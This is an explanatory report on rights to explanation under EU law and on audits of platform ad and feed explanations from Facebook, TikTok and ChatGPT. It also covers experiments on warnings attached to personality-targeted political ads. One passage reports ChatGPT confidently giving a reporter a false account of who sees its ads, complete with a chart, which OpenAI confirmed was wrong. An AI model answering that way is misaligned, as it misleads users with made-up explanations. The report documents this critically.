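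An expert advising the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor and a year's worth of other scores, so that its account could be checked. The Court of Justice instead held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and what result it produced. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

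The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested a counterfactual explanation instead, telling CK how far the result would have changed with different personal data. Companies often object that such details are trade secrets. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

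This requires an explanation to be faithful as well as clear, which is more than most of the researchers' definitions in the previous section require. The bank that told a rejected woman to earn more, without telling her that a man would have got the loan, could hardly claim to have shown her which of her data it used. But an explanation short enough for CK to follow is also hard for her to verify, and if the company claims secrecy, she depends on someone else to verify it.

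CK could use Article 15(1)(h) because the operator had refused her something. The credit agency could not avoid the article by replying that the operator had made the decision, because the Court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts. B's case is harder because Europe's data protection authorities, in the same guidance that the Court relied on in CK's case, took the view that targeted advertising usually has no similarly significant effect. They allowed for exceptions, including advertising that uses knowledge of a person's vulnerabilities. B could argue that the banner falls under that exception, but would first have to know that the shop had such knowledge.

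B might have more success with the ordinary right of access, which does not depend on a significant decision. It covers a person's data and a company's purposes for using them, and the Court confirmed that people can obtain profiles the company has generated about them. The shop might therefore have to reveal its estimate. Without an account of the logic, though, B might receive only the number 0.2 and the word "marketing". The GDPR also lets people object to direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the company must then stop. If a banner on the shop's own site counts as direct marketing, B can use this right without receiving an explanation.

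The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk). It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on output from certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment, education or credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

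Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR right does not. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* reproduces a recital that refers to decisions based "mainly" on an AI system's output, so an employer cannot avoid the duty to explain by having a manager approve whatever the system recommends. But the article applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, and online shopping is not on the high-risk list. The list does include systems intended to influence how people vote, though showing a voter a tailored advertisement is not clearly a "decision" about them, so Article 86 may be little use to them.

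### What platforms and advertisers must disclose unasked

People have to invoke all these rights themselves. Other rules forbid certain designs or require companies to disclose information, whether or not anyone asks. Most are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The EU also adopted a regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025.

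| Provision | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 25 | Online platforms | No interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise distort free and informed decisions |
| DSA Article 26 | Online platforms that show advertisements | Say who paid, give the main parameters that determined who sees the advertisement, and say how to change them; no profiling with sensitive data such as health or political opinions |
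| DSA Article 27 | Online platforms with recommender systems | State the main parameters in the terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them |
| DSA Article 28 | Online platforms | No advertisements based on profiling for users they are reasonably certain are minors |
| DSA Article 38 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | At least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling |
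| Political advertising regulation | Organisations that sponsor, publish or target political advertisements | Label the advertisement and name its sponsor; target online only with explicit consent and without sensitive data; explain the targeting, including any use of AI |
| AI Act Article 50 | Providers and users of certain AI systems | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, or when one is recognising their emotions |

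A shop that sells only its own stock is not an online platform, so none of the DSA's rules apply to B's banner. They might apply on a marketplace, but Article 25 excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, including much of what people usually call manipulative design. Platforms meet the duty to explain advertisements with labels such as "Why am I seeing this?", and the law leaves them considerable room to decide which parameters are the "main" ones.

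Article 50's duty to tell people about emotion recognition also has a gap, because the Act counts a system as emotion recognition only if it works from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A company that inferred from a teenager's posts that she felt "worthless" would not have to tell her under this rule.

The political advertising rules come closest to what B needs, because they require an explanation of the targeting's goals and logic, and of why its parameters were chosen. A voter could in principle learn that a party had picked her out for a message about crime, and why. Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025 because of the new rules, so their services now carry much less of it. Where such advertisements still appear, it is far from certain that a warning helps people resist them.

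### Where the law stands in late 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The most important delay is to companies' obligations for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Most of Article 50 was due to apply in August 2026. The Omnibus did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*).

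The right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to have applied since August, because the article is in a different chapter from the postponed obligations. But the record-keeping and transparency requirements that would support a good explanation do not apply until the end of 2027.

The ban on manipulation took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A year after the ban took effect, another instalment of FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. Enforcement is split among many national bodies, and the high threshold for harm may also be deterring them.

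The Commission has made more use of the DSA. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly because X sold blue "verified" ticks without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts, which the Commission considered deceptive design. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the DSA, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. Neither case depended on whether the company had explained itself to users.

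On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed another law, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. That directive predates the attention economy and personalisation, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban false claims that a product is almost sold out. It would also extend the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The ban would cover B's shop, and B would not need to show significant harm.

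The proposal is weaker on prediction. According to the blog, the Commission's own impact assessment favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but the proposal restricts only advertising that targets minors or uses sensitive data. It would not cover advertising that targets adults based on a record of buying shoes in a hurry. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. However, the circumstances must be grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement, and a weakness for scarce shoes probably would not qualify.

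The main requirement for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling is an off switch. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies test and profit from. She compares the switch to cookie banners, where companies made a genuine choice difficult to exercise. The Commission considered turning these features off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred having to opt in.

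The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and it would not apply until a year after it entered into force.

### Whether explanation is the right remedy

In the 2017 article *Slave to the Algorithm?*, the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. Much of their case concerns the work it leaves to the individual, who has to discover that a system made a decision about them, work out whether the law applies, request an explanation, understand it and then pursue a complaint against an organisation with far more time and expertise. Edwards and Veale call the belief that such a right will protect people a "transparency fallacy", and liken it to the belief that people consent to privacy notices they never read.

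Edwards and Veale add that explaining a decision to one person is a poor way to discover harm to a group, since a rejected applicant cannot see how the system treats everyone else. Often, people would also rather the decision had not been made than have it explained. Edwards and Veale would rely more on duties that bind companies before anyone complains, such as assessing a system's impact in advance, and on rights to erase personal data or move it elsewhere.

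The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends the right in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She bases it on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their interests to institutions that have power over them. To do this, they need to know the rules an institution uses to make decisions, so that they can plan ahead and hold it to account for its mistakes. Even if a regulator had thoroughly audited Dun & Bradstreet, CK would not have learned from the audit what to change before applying for another phone contract.

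Vredenburgh's argument is about hierarchical institutions that people cannot easily avoid, so it applies well to credit agencies but poorly to shoe shops. Edwards and Veale have the stronger case on manipulation. CK knew that the operator had turned her down and had reason to ask why, whereas B saw a banner, bought some shoes and has no refusal to contest. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumers' organisation BEUC, recommends that the EU tie explanations to enforcement and redress. That would lighten the burden on people like CK, but a right to request an explanation does little for somebody who has not noticed anything to ask about.

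### Which of the five conditions the law requires

European law is strictest about accuracy. After CK's case, a company must describe what it "actually applied", at least for significant automated decisions.

European law requires disclosure of the inference and the aim only in some cases. The political advertising rules require disclosure of the targeting's goals. The GDPR requires a company to disclose its purposes for using someone's data, but a shop can describe these as "marketing" without mentioning scarcity. No current rule plainly requires the shop to tell B, unprompted, that it showed the banner because it expects B to give in.

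The law requires an explanation to be concise, intelligible and easy to find, but a company need not check that anyone has found or understood it. DARPA's research teams had to test users' understanding, but a platform with 45 million users does not have to.

The law does more to give people ways to act. CK could contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene, users of the largest platforms can choose a feed without profiling, and B can object to direct marketing. But people usually have to find and use these options themselves, which is Domínguez de Olazábal's complaint about the off switch.

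No rule requires that an explanation change anyone's judgement or conduct. A company that explained its banners accurately, in plain language and with a link to the settings, could fully meet its duties to explain even if it found in tests that customers bought exactly as before.

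## "Why am I seeing this?": explanations of ads and feeds

Facebook introduced its "Why am I seeing this ad?" button in 2014, long before the DSA required platforms to explain their ads. TikTok added "Why this video", which gives reasons for the videos in its feed, in December 2022. Researchers have since checked the explanations from both features against known facts, such as whom an advertiser had targeted or what an account had done.

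### What the user sees

Facebook users can open an explanation from the top of any advertisement. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) describes the current version. The explanation lists the advertiser's choices, such as an age range, a location or an interest, and since 2023 it has also listed some of the user's own activity.

*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a paper on advertising law, records an explanation Facebook gave one of the paper's authors in November 2024. Facebook told him he was seeing an advertisement because he communicated in English, was at least 25 and lived mainly in the Netherlands. It also said he had interacted with advertisements about "video games, productivity and clothing" and with pages and posts about "music, travel and graphic novels". This is more detailed than an explanation such as "Because you viewed shoes", but he still could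 not tell which of the six interests had mattered, or what Facebook expected him to do when he saw the advertisement.

TikTok puts its explanation in the Share menu, where few people would think to look. The user gets a couple of reasons, but TikTok says only that the reasons "may include" these, as Social Media Today pointed out when the feature appeared. A reporter for dot.LA tried it on a video of a historic cemetery. TikTok said the reporter had shared similar videos, followed the creator and tended to watch longer videos. These reasons would have applied equally to another video the same creator had posted at about the same time, with about as many views, so the reporter still did not know why TikTok had picked this one.

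### Facebook's reasons, compared with real campaigns

Outsiders normally can't know why an advertisement reached someone. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and others solved this problem by placing advertisements themselves. They persuaded 35 colleagues and relatives to install a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanations. Then they bought 135 campaigns recommending holidays in Saarbrücken or Nice, and aimed them at these volunteers using attributes from Facebook's menus. Ninety-six campaigns reached at least one volunteer, which gave the researchers 254 explanations to compare with the targeting they had chosen.

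The researchers ran 79 campaigns targeting people who had two or three attributes, and Facebook never named more than one attribute in its explanations. In 23 campaigns that combined two attributes of the same type, such as two interests, Facebook always named the more common one, which did less to single the person out. For example, when the researchers targeted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), Facebook mentioned video games.

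This made it easy for advertisers to hide what they were doing. An article in The Conversation by one of the researchers gives the example of an advertiser who targets people with incomes below $20,000 a year. The advertiser could add a second requirement that nearly everyone meets, such as using a mobile phone. The audience would hardly change, but Facebook would probably tell people they were seeing the ad because they used a mobile phone.

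Some of what Facebook suggested was also wrong. In 65 campaigns the researchers specified no location, yet in every explanation Facebook suggested that the advertiser might want people living in or near a particular place, which was always where the volunteer was at the time. Andreou and colleagues suspected that Facebook filled in the location automatically, and did not think the company meant to mislead anyone. When the researchers targeted people using information from Acxiom, a company that collects and sells personal data, Facebook named Acxiom but not the attribute they had used. Attributes from such companies included people's net worth and how they used credit cards.

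Facebook also had a page showing people what it had inferred about them, which listed an average of 247 attributes per volunteer. The list was incomplete. For 24 of the volunteers, the researchers found a total of 205 attributes that appeared in ad explanations but never on this page. Facebook gave reasons for the interests it listed there, but 97% of the reasons were vague. For example, it told people that they had liked a related page without naming that page.

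### When software chooses the audience

Facebook's ad targeting has changed since these results. Between 2022 and 2024 it removed thousands of targeting categories, after lawsuits over discrimination and amid concern about political advertising. Advertisers can now let a tool called Advantage+ choose their audience. It looks for likely customers using people's past purchases and browsing, and the behaviour of similar people.

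An explanation based on the advertiser's choices works poorly for this system. If B's shop advertised on Facebook through Advantage+, it might specify only adults in B's country. Facebook could then report the shop's choices accurately and in full, and B would learn nothing about why the ad went to B rather than to A. The section on the user's activity, which Facebook added in 2023, could help, but only if it showed which activity had mattered.

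Castleman and Korolova looked for signs of the problem in early 2024. They recruited 201 Facebook users, who sent in 3,868 advertisements and their explanations over three rounds about a week apart. Some advertisements were plainly local, such as those that named a town or gave a local phone number. One would expect the explanation of a local advertisement to mention the area or something the person had done, but 67% of these explanations contained only generic facts, such as that the person was an adult in the United States. The researchers could not tell which advertisements had used Advantage+, so its role is a plausible guess.

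They also tested "See less", a setting that is supposed to reduce ads on a chosen topic. They randomly picked half the participants to use it for either parenting or weight control, topics that can distress people. The share of parenting ads fell from 16.3% to 13.9% among those who asked to see fewer of them, and rose from 13.0% to 19.1% among the others. The share of weight-control ads rose in both groups, from 3.8% to 11.4% among those who used the setting and from 2.9% to 16.1% among those who did not.

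Neither difference was statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the setting is ineffective. That may be too strong, because both differences are in the direction expected if the setting worked a little, and a study with at most 22 advertisements per person could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers had also asked participants who saw no advertisements on their topic to visit relevant companies' websites, which probably explains some of the increase. Still, someone who asks for fewer dieting advertisements and then sees three times as many has not received what Facebook offered.

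They suggest this is because "See less" stops advertisers from targeting people by their interest in a topic. If an advertiser selects no interests and leaves the targeting to Facebook's software, the setting may have nothing to block.

### Reasons that were false

Facebook's explanations were mostly incomplete, whereas TikTok gave reasons that could not have been true. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) used automated accounts to collect many videos and TikTok's explanations for showing them. The researchers controlled the accounts, so they could compare TikTok's reasons with a complete record of what each account had watched, liked or commented on.

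TikTok's explanations always included some generic reasons, such as that a video was popular in the user's country. Many of the more personal reasons contradicted what the accounts had done. One account had never commented on anything, but TikTok's explanations for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account included "You commented on similar videos".

Most people would not catch such a mistake, since they do not keep a list of their comments. Judging explanations by users' opinions of them is therefore risky. In *Understanding the "Why"*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) described the explanations on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X to 120 participants, who rated them for qualities such as clarity, trust and whether they could act on them. Participants generally found the explanations satisfactory, though many doubted that the platforms were disclosing everything. People who knew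 more about how algorithms work gave higher ratings, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation.

Alam and colleagues conclude that better design is not enough and that users need to understand more about algorithms. That may be true, but the ratings do not measure whether the explanations protected anyone. Participants were judging descriptions, so they could not check the reasons against their own behaviour and had no influence to resist. They could truthfully give "You commented on similar videos" full marks for clarity even if that explanation would not protect them from manipulation.

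### Whether "Not Interested" works

A user who learns why a video appeared may want to stop seeing others like it. *Behind the Feed* (Guo and Wei, 2026) examined what six social media apps offer such users, and counted 210 labels, explanations and controls that concern the platforms' decisions. Of the 114 about recommendations, only 9% were visible beside the post, 7% led to a history or log the user could check, and 2% offered a way to contest the decision. Of the 67 about advertisements, 36% were visible this way, but none offered a way to contest a decision. Across all 210, only 9% told people how long a choice would last or what it would affect. Guo and Wei treat these figures as a snapshot because apps differ between users and change often.

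TikTok's main control is a "Not Interested" button, which users can reach through the Share menu or by pressing and holding on a video. Many users complain that it does nothing. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested it with automated accounts on simulated phones. They copied an account's viewing history to new accounts, then made these accounts behave differently to see how their feeds diverged.

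Each run had three phases of 200 videos. In the first, an account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, and then went through its feed, watching everything on the topic and skipping the rest. TikTok adapted quickly, and 89 of the 200 videos in the feed were about betting, compared with 3 for an account that skipped everything. In the second phase, copies of the account rejected the topic, some by skipping every video about it and others by watching each one and then marking it "Not Interested". In the third, some copies kept rejecting the topic and others went back to watching it.

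In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account that had never shown interest in cooking. The 15 full runs, five for each topic, gave more mixed results. The researchers counted a "relapse" when an account that had gone back to watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin that was still refusing them.

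| Topic | Runs where "Not Interested" beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

TikTok's "Not Interested" button usually works better than skipping videos, and complaints that it does nothing are too harsh, at least for an account that uses it on every unwanted video. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* (2026) reports that unwanted topics can return within minutes once people stop pressing the button. But the accounts where this happened had also started watching the videos again, so TikTok could reasonably reply that it was responding to a change of mind.

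That reply is less convincing for someone trying to give up gambling. Suppose he marks every betting video "Not Interested" for a week and then, on a bad evening, watches several to the end. His refusals are better evidence of what he would endorse on reflection than his lapse is. In five of the 15 runs, TikTok's feed followed the renewed watching despite the earlier refusals. A control designed to protect him would keep following his refusals until he withdrew them.

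Real users are also less persistent than Kaplan and colleagues' accounts, and have more than one interest. In 2022, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used data from more than 20,000 volunteers to study YouTube's controls. It found that the "Not interested" button prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. Mozilla measured something different, so its figures do not show that TikTok's button is better. Findings about TikTok may also become outdated quickly. *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, by researchers at the Slovak institute KInIT, reports great difficulty in repeating earlier studies of the app.

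### Advertisements inside ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans may see a labelled advertisement below ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI says that advertisements do not affect answers and that it does not place them near sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics.

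Users can learn why an ad appeared in ChatGPT by opening the ad's menu and selecting "About this ad". A more general panel, "What shapes the ads you see", lists the current conversation, ads the user has hidden or engaged with, past chats, and memory (what ChatGPT has stored about the user).

These are inputs to a prediction. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* adds that the system selects advertisements by "expected relevance and outcomes" and also considers advertisers' bids. An expected outcome is presumably a forecast of what the user will do, such as click or buy. In OpenAI's own example, somebody looking up recipes sees an advertisement for meal kits, and the reason is clear without knowing the forecast. But suppose someone has spent months telling ChatGPT that all their friends earn more than they do, and then sees an advertisement for an expensive watch. The explanation "Your past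 chats and memory" might be true, but they would not learn from it which chats had mattered or whether the system had detected their envy.

Users can also share an advertisement with ChatGPT and keep asking questions about it, but ChatGPT may have to guess why they were shown it. OpenAI runs advertising on separate systems from the chat model. It says that this option shares the advertisement, but does not mention sharing the reasons for choosing it. When an AdExchanger reporter asked ChatGPT why they were not seeing advertisements, it replied that only people on mobile phones got them, and produced a chart. OpenAI confirmed that this was wrong.

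ChatGPT gives people more options for controlling advertisements than Facebook's "See less" does. They can turn off personalisation or delete the data that OpenAI uses for advertising, and Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that some users must opt in before personalisation starts. Without personalisation, the current conversation still determines which advertisements appear. People on the Free plan can remove advertisements, but they get fewer messages and lose features such as image generation. B's shop offers no such choice, though the people who most need free access to ChatGPT may also find it hardest to choose this option.

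### Why platforms keep explanations short

Andreou and colleagues accept some of the platforms' reasons for explaining so little. Whether someone sees an ad depends on what the platform has inferred about them, whom the advertiser wants to reach, what rival advertisers bid and who else is online. A full explanation would overwhelm most people. A platform may also regard its inference methods as intellectual property.

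Machine learning makes it harder to give a short, accurate reason. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, engineers at Meta, worked on the 2023 version of Facebook's explanation. They describe the data its advertising models use as "extremely complex" and say the models make connections that are not intuitive. If thousands of weak signals each contributed a little, an explanation that named only two would be misleading.

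Advertisers and video makers might also exploit what they learn from explanations. If TikTok disclosed exactly what gets a video recommended, spammers would know what to make. TikTok could not easily limit the information to ordinary users, since Mousavi and colleagues used automated accounts to collect its explanations in bulk.

These arguments have some force, but they do not fully excuse the platforms. The need for brevity does not explain why Facebook named the most common attribute. Andreou and colleagues suggest that it could rank attributes by rarity, which would take up no more space and tell people more. TikTok told an account that it had commented on videos when it had not, and complexity does not excuse this, since a platform can say when a reason is too hard to find.

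An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that companies benefit from making their feeds seem too vast to understand, because they can then take credit for the good results and avoid blame for the bad ones. According to the essay, the major feeds all work in much the same way. They select a pool of posts, rank them by how well a model predicts they will serve the company's goals, and assemble the feed from the ranking. YouTube, for example, predicts how long someone will watch a video and how much they will value it. The essay proposes a short "Feed Card" for each platform, like the sticker in the window of a new car, listing facts such as what its feed is designed to maximise.

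A Feed Card would be the same for everyone, so it would not tell the man trying to give up gambling why betting videos had come back. But a platform could add one short sentence to each video, such as "We expect you to watch this to the end." This would reveal no formula and would tell spammers little they did not already know. It would also disclose what the platform wants the user to do next, which TikTok's list of past behaviour leaves out. The platform would still struggle to explain why it expected this man in particular to watch to the end, and the engineers' point about complexity is hard to answer here.

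## Warnings on political ads matched to personality

Users of Facebook and TikTok have to look for an explanation, and few will. A warning that covers an ad until the reader closes it is much harder to miss. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested such a warning on political ads matched to the reader's personality in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. "Microtargeting" here means choosing or writing a message to fit the recipient's inferred characteristics.

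### Fifteen ads and five warnings

The researchers focused on one trait, openness to experience. People high in openness look for new experiences and like to examine themselves, while people low in it prefer the familiar and traditional. They drew the ads from 1,552 political ads that ran on Facebook in the UK between December 2019 and December 2021. A language model scored the text of each ad for how well it would appeal to people high in openness.

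All participants had scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness on a questionnaire. Each person saw 15 ads in random order, ten that matched their level of openness and five that did not. On five of the matching ads, picked at random, a warning popup covered the ad until the participant closed it. Participants rated every ad by marking on a five-point scale how much they agreed with statements such as "I would click on this link after seeing the ad". Because each participant rated all three kinds of ad (a within-subject design), the researchers could compare the same person's ratings of ads with and without warnings.

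The researchers ran the experiment three times. In Study 1, the popup included a short account of microtargeting and its dangers. In Study 2a, they moved that account into the instructions and shortened the popup to "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you," followed by a note that such content was probably the result of "psychological microtargeting". The instructions explained that a browser extension had compared the ad's text with the participant's earlier answers to a personality test, and participants took a quiz question to check that they had understood. Study 2b repeated Study 2a with people who had never taken part in the team's experiments on microtargeting.

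| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching ads (points out of 5) | Drop caused by the warning | Power to detect a 5% drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 99.5% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 94.6% |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 99.1% |

Matching ads scored higher than the others in all three studies, and the warning made little difference. Its effect was statistically significant only in Study 2b, and only narrowly (p = 0.046). The last column gives each study's chance of detecting the warning's effect if it had cut the ratings of matching ads by 5%. An earlier pilot with 565 people had only a 25% chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers were looking for, so they changed the design.

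Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no meaningful impact, which is a little stronger than their numbers support. Participants gave the matching ads about 2.7 or 2.8 points on average, so a 5% drop is about 0.14 points, which is most of the advantage that matching gave an ad. The studies would therefore very likely have detected a warning that removed the whole advantage, but they could easily have missed one that removed a quarter of it. The researchers also tested whether the effect was small enough to ignore, treating anything below 0.126 points as practically zero. By that standard, a warning could remove more than half of the advantage and still count as having practically no effect. Averaged over the three studies, the warning removed about 0.04 points of an advantage of about 0.18, so it is a poor defence, though it may have some value.

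The design may also understate the warning's effect. Participants knew that only some of the matching ads would carry a popup, so they may have been wary of the unmarked ones too, which would shrink the measured difference between marked and unmarked ads.

Other limits make it hard to say what would happen in an election. The ads were text only, without pictures or the advertiser's name, so participants who took the warning seriously could not consider who was trying to persuade them. The studies left out the 40% of people in the middle of the openness scale, for whom matching on openness presumably matters less. The ratings were also people's own judgements of how persuasive an ad was. Carrella and colleagues cite a study of anti-vaping ads in which such ratings predicted how susceptible people were to vaping much later, but critics doubt that ratings show which messages work. Someone who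 has read the warning might also give an ad a high score because it is clearly well targeted, without becoming more likely to vote for anyone.

### How much there was to protect people from

The warning was an idea from an earlier paper by three of the same researchers. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, set out to test what they called a "manipulation machine", in which software infers people's personalities and rewrites political messages to suit them. They measured how badly an ad fitted its reader with a simple formula:

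mismatch = | reader's openness − ad's openness |

Both quantities are in standard deviations from the average. A reader one standard deviation above average who sees an ad one standard deviation below average has a mismatch of 2. Among 440 people who rated ten real Facebook ads, each unit of mismatch lowered an ad's rating by 0.07 points out of 5. In a repeat with about 800 people, the drop was 0.08 points. That reader would rate the ad roughly 0.15 points lower than one that fitted perfectly.

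The researchers then had language models write two versions of each ad, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The effect was smaller with these ads, and each unit of mismatch lowered the score by 0.03 points when a February 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote them. With the older GPT-3, the drop was 0.01 points and not statistically significant. Both models are several generations out of date, and a current one might do better.

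Simchon and colleagues call these effects "rather small" but argue that they would add up. In their simulation, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000 who saw the ads, and elections can be decided by smaller margins. However, the simulation counted a person as persuaded if their rating of the ad rose above the middle of the scale, which is a much smaller change than changing their vote.

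The psychologist Tom Stafford reanalyzed the same data in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* and was not worried by the results. Some people found all the ads much more persuasive than other people did, and some ads were much more persuasive than others. The effect of personality matching was tiny compared with either difference. Stafford concludes that a campaign would do better to find an ad that works on everyone.

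Other experiments on tailored political messages have had mixed results. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write messages for people with particular characteristics, and these persuaded no better than untailored ones. In an interview with the Oxford Internet Institute, Hackenburg suggested that either tailored text is a weak technique or GPT-4 was bad at it. But MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes an experiment in which choosing ads by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best ad. This large gain came from picking among existing ads by an obvious characteristic, which did not require finding a psychological weakness.

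Carrella and colleagues picked among real ads instead of rewriting them. Those ads differ in what they propose as well as in how they are written, and people high in openness tend to lean left, so some of the "targeting advantage" could be ordinary political agreement. The much weaker effect of rewriting, which keeps the proposal the same, is consistent with that. If that is right, a warning about an ad's style is unlikely to have much effect, because a voter who agrees with a policy has no reason to change her mind when she learns that the ad's wording suits her.

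### When an explanation puts people off

Some explanations do make people less interested in an ad. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, first asked 149 people which ways of targeting ads they found acceptable. People objected to companies using data from other websites and inferring things about them. They minded much less when companies used their activity on the same site or information they had provided themselves.

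The researchers then tested whether disclosing these practices changed how people responded to an ad. In one experiment, 348 people filled in a short profile and later saw an ad for an online art gallery. Some saw no explanation, while others read that the ad was based on information "that you stated about you" or "that we inferred about you". Average interest in the gallery was 2.96 out of 7 with no explanation and 3.10 when the information was stated, not a significant difference. Interest fell to 2.52 when the information was inferred. In another experiment, with 449 people and an ad for a bookshop, interest fell from 3.87 to 2.83 when people read that the ad drew on their browsing elsewhere.

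Learning that information had been inferred thus cut interest by about 15%, whereas Carrella and colleagues' popup cut ratings by 1% or 2%. The popup may have had less effect because, as Carrella and colleagues suggest, participants knew that their personality scores came from questionnaires they had filled in on the same survey platform. Kim and colleagues would class this as stated information, and in their study disclosing stated information did not reduce interest in the gallery. A popup that read "This party worked out your personality from your browsing" might have a larger effect, and it would be closer to what a real campaign would have to admit.

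A company can also use an explanation to sell more. Kim and colleagues ran two field experiments on websites where members of loyalty schemes spend their points. On one, with 9,079 users, they changed the heading above a list of products from "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". Users clicked on the products about 10% of the time instead of 9%, and spent more on them. On the other site, with 1,862 users, the heading "Recommended based on what you've shared with us" raised the click rate from 8% to 12%, but not the amount spent. The researchers attribute the increases to trust in the loyalty schemes, but they did not vary trust, so they cannot be sure.

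People in these experiments reacted to how a company had got its information. That's reasonable to care about, but it doesn't reliably show whether the company is manipulating them. A company can use an inference to make a useful suggestion, or exploit a weakness that somebody freely told it about. B, for example, might be reassured by a true statement that the low-stock banner was "based on your clicks on our site", and would then be more likely to buy.

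These findings also give companies a reason to disclose only practices people accept. Leslie John, one of the three researchers, told The Intercept that firms have "a disincentive" to reveal unsavoury uses of data.

### Teaching people to recognise targeting

An alternative to labelling each ad is to teach people to notice which ads are aimed at them. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) tried this with ads for beauty products in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*. Five of the ads were designed for extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five for introverts. The participants, women aged 18 to 40 in the UK, had to say whether each ad was targeted at their own personality.

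In the first experiment, with 284 women, half began by answering eight questions about how extraverted they were and seeing how they compared with other people. They then judged 90% of the ads correctly. The other half did the same for an unrelated trait and judged 64% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A second experiment, with 544 women, tested the parts of the lesson separately. Women who answered the questions about extraversion but got no feedback were right 83% of the time. Those who only read a description of extraversion were right 72% of the time, about the same as the 70% for women who read about the unrelated trait. So people had to think about where they stood on the trait the advertisers were using, because just learning which trait it was did not help.

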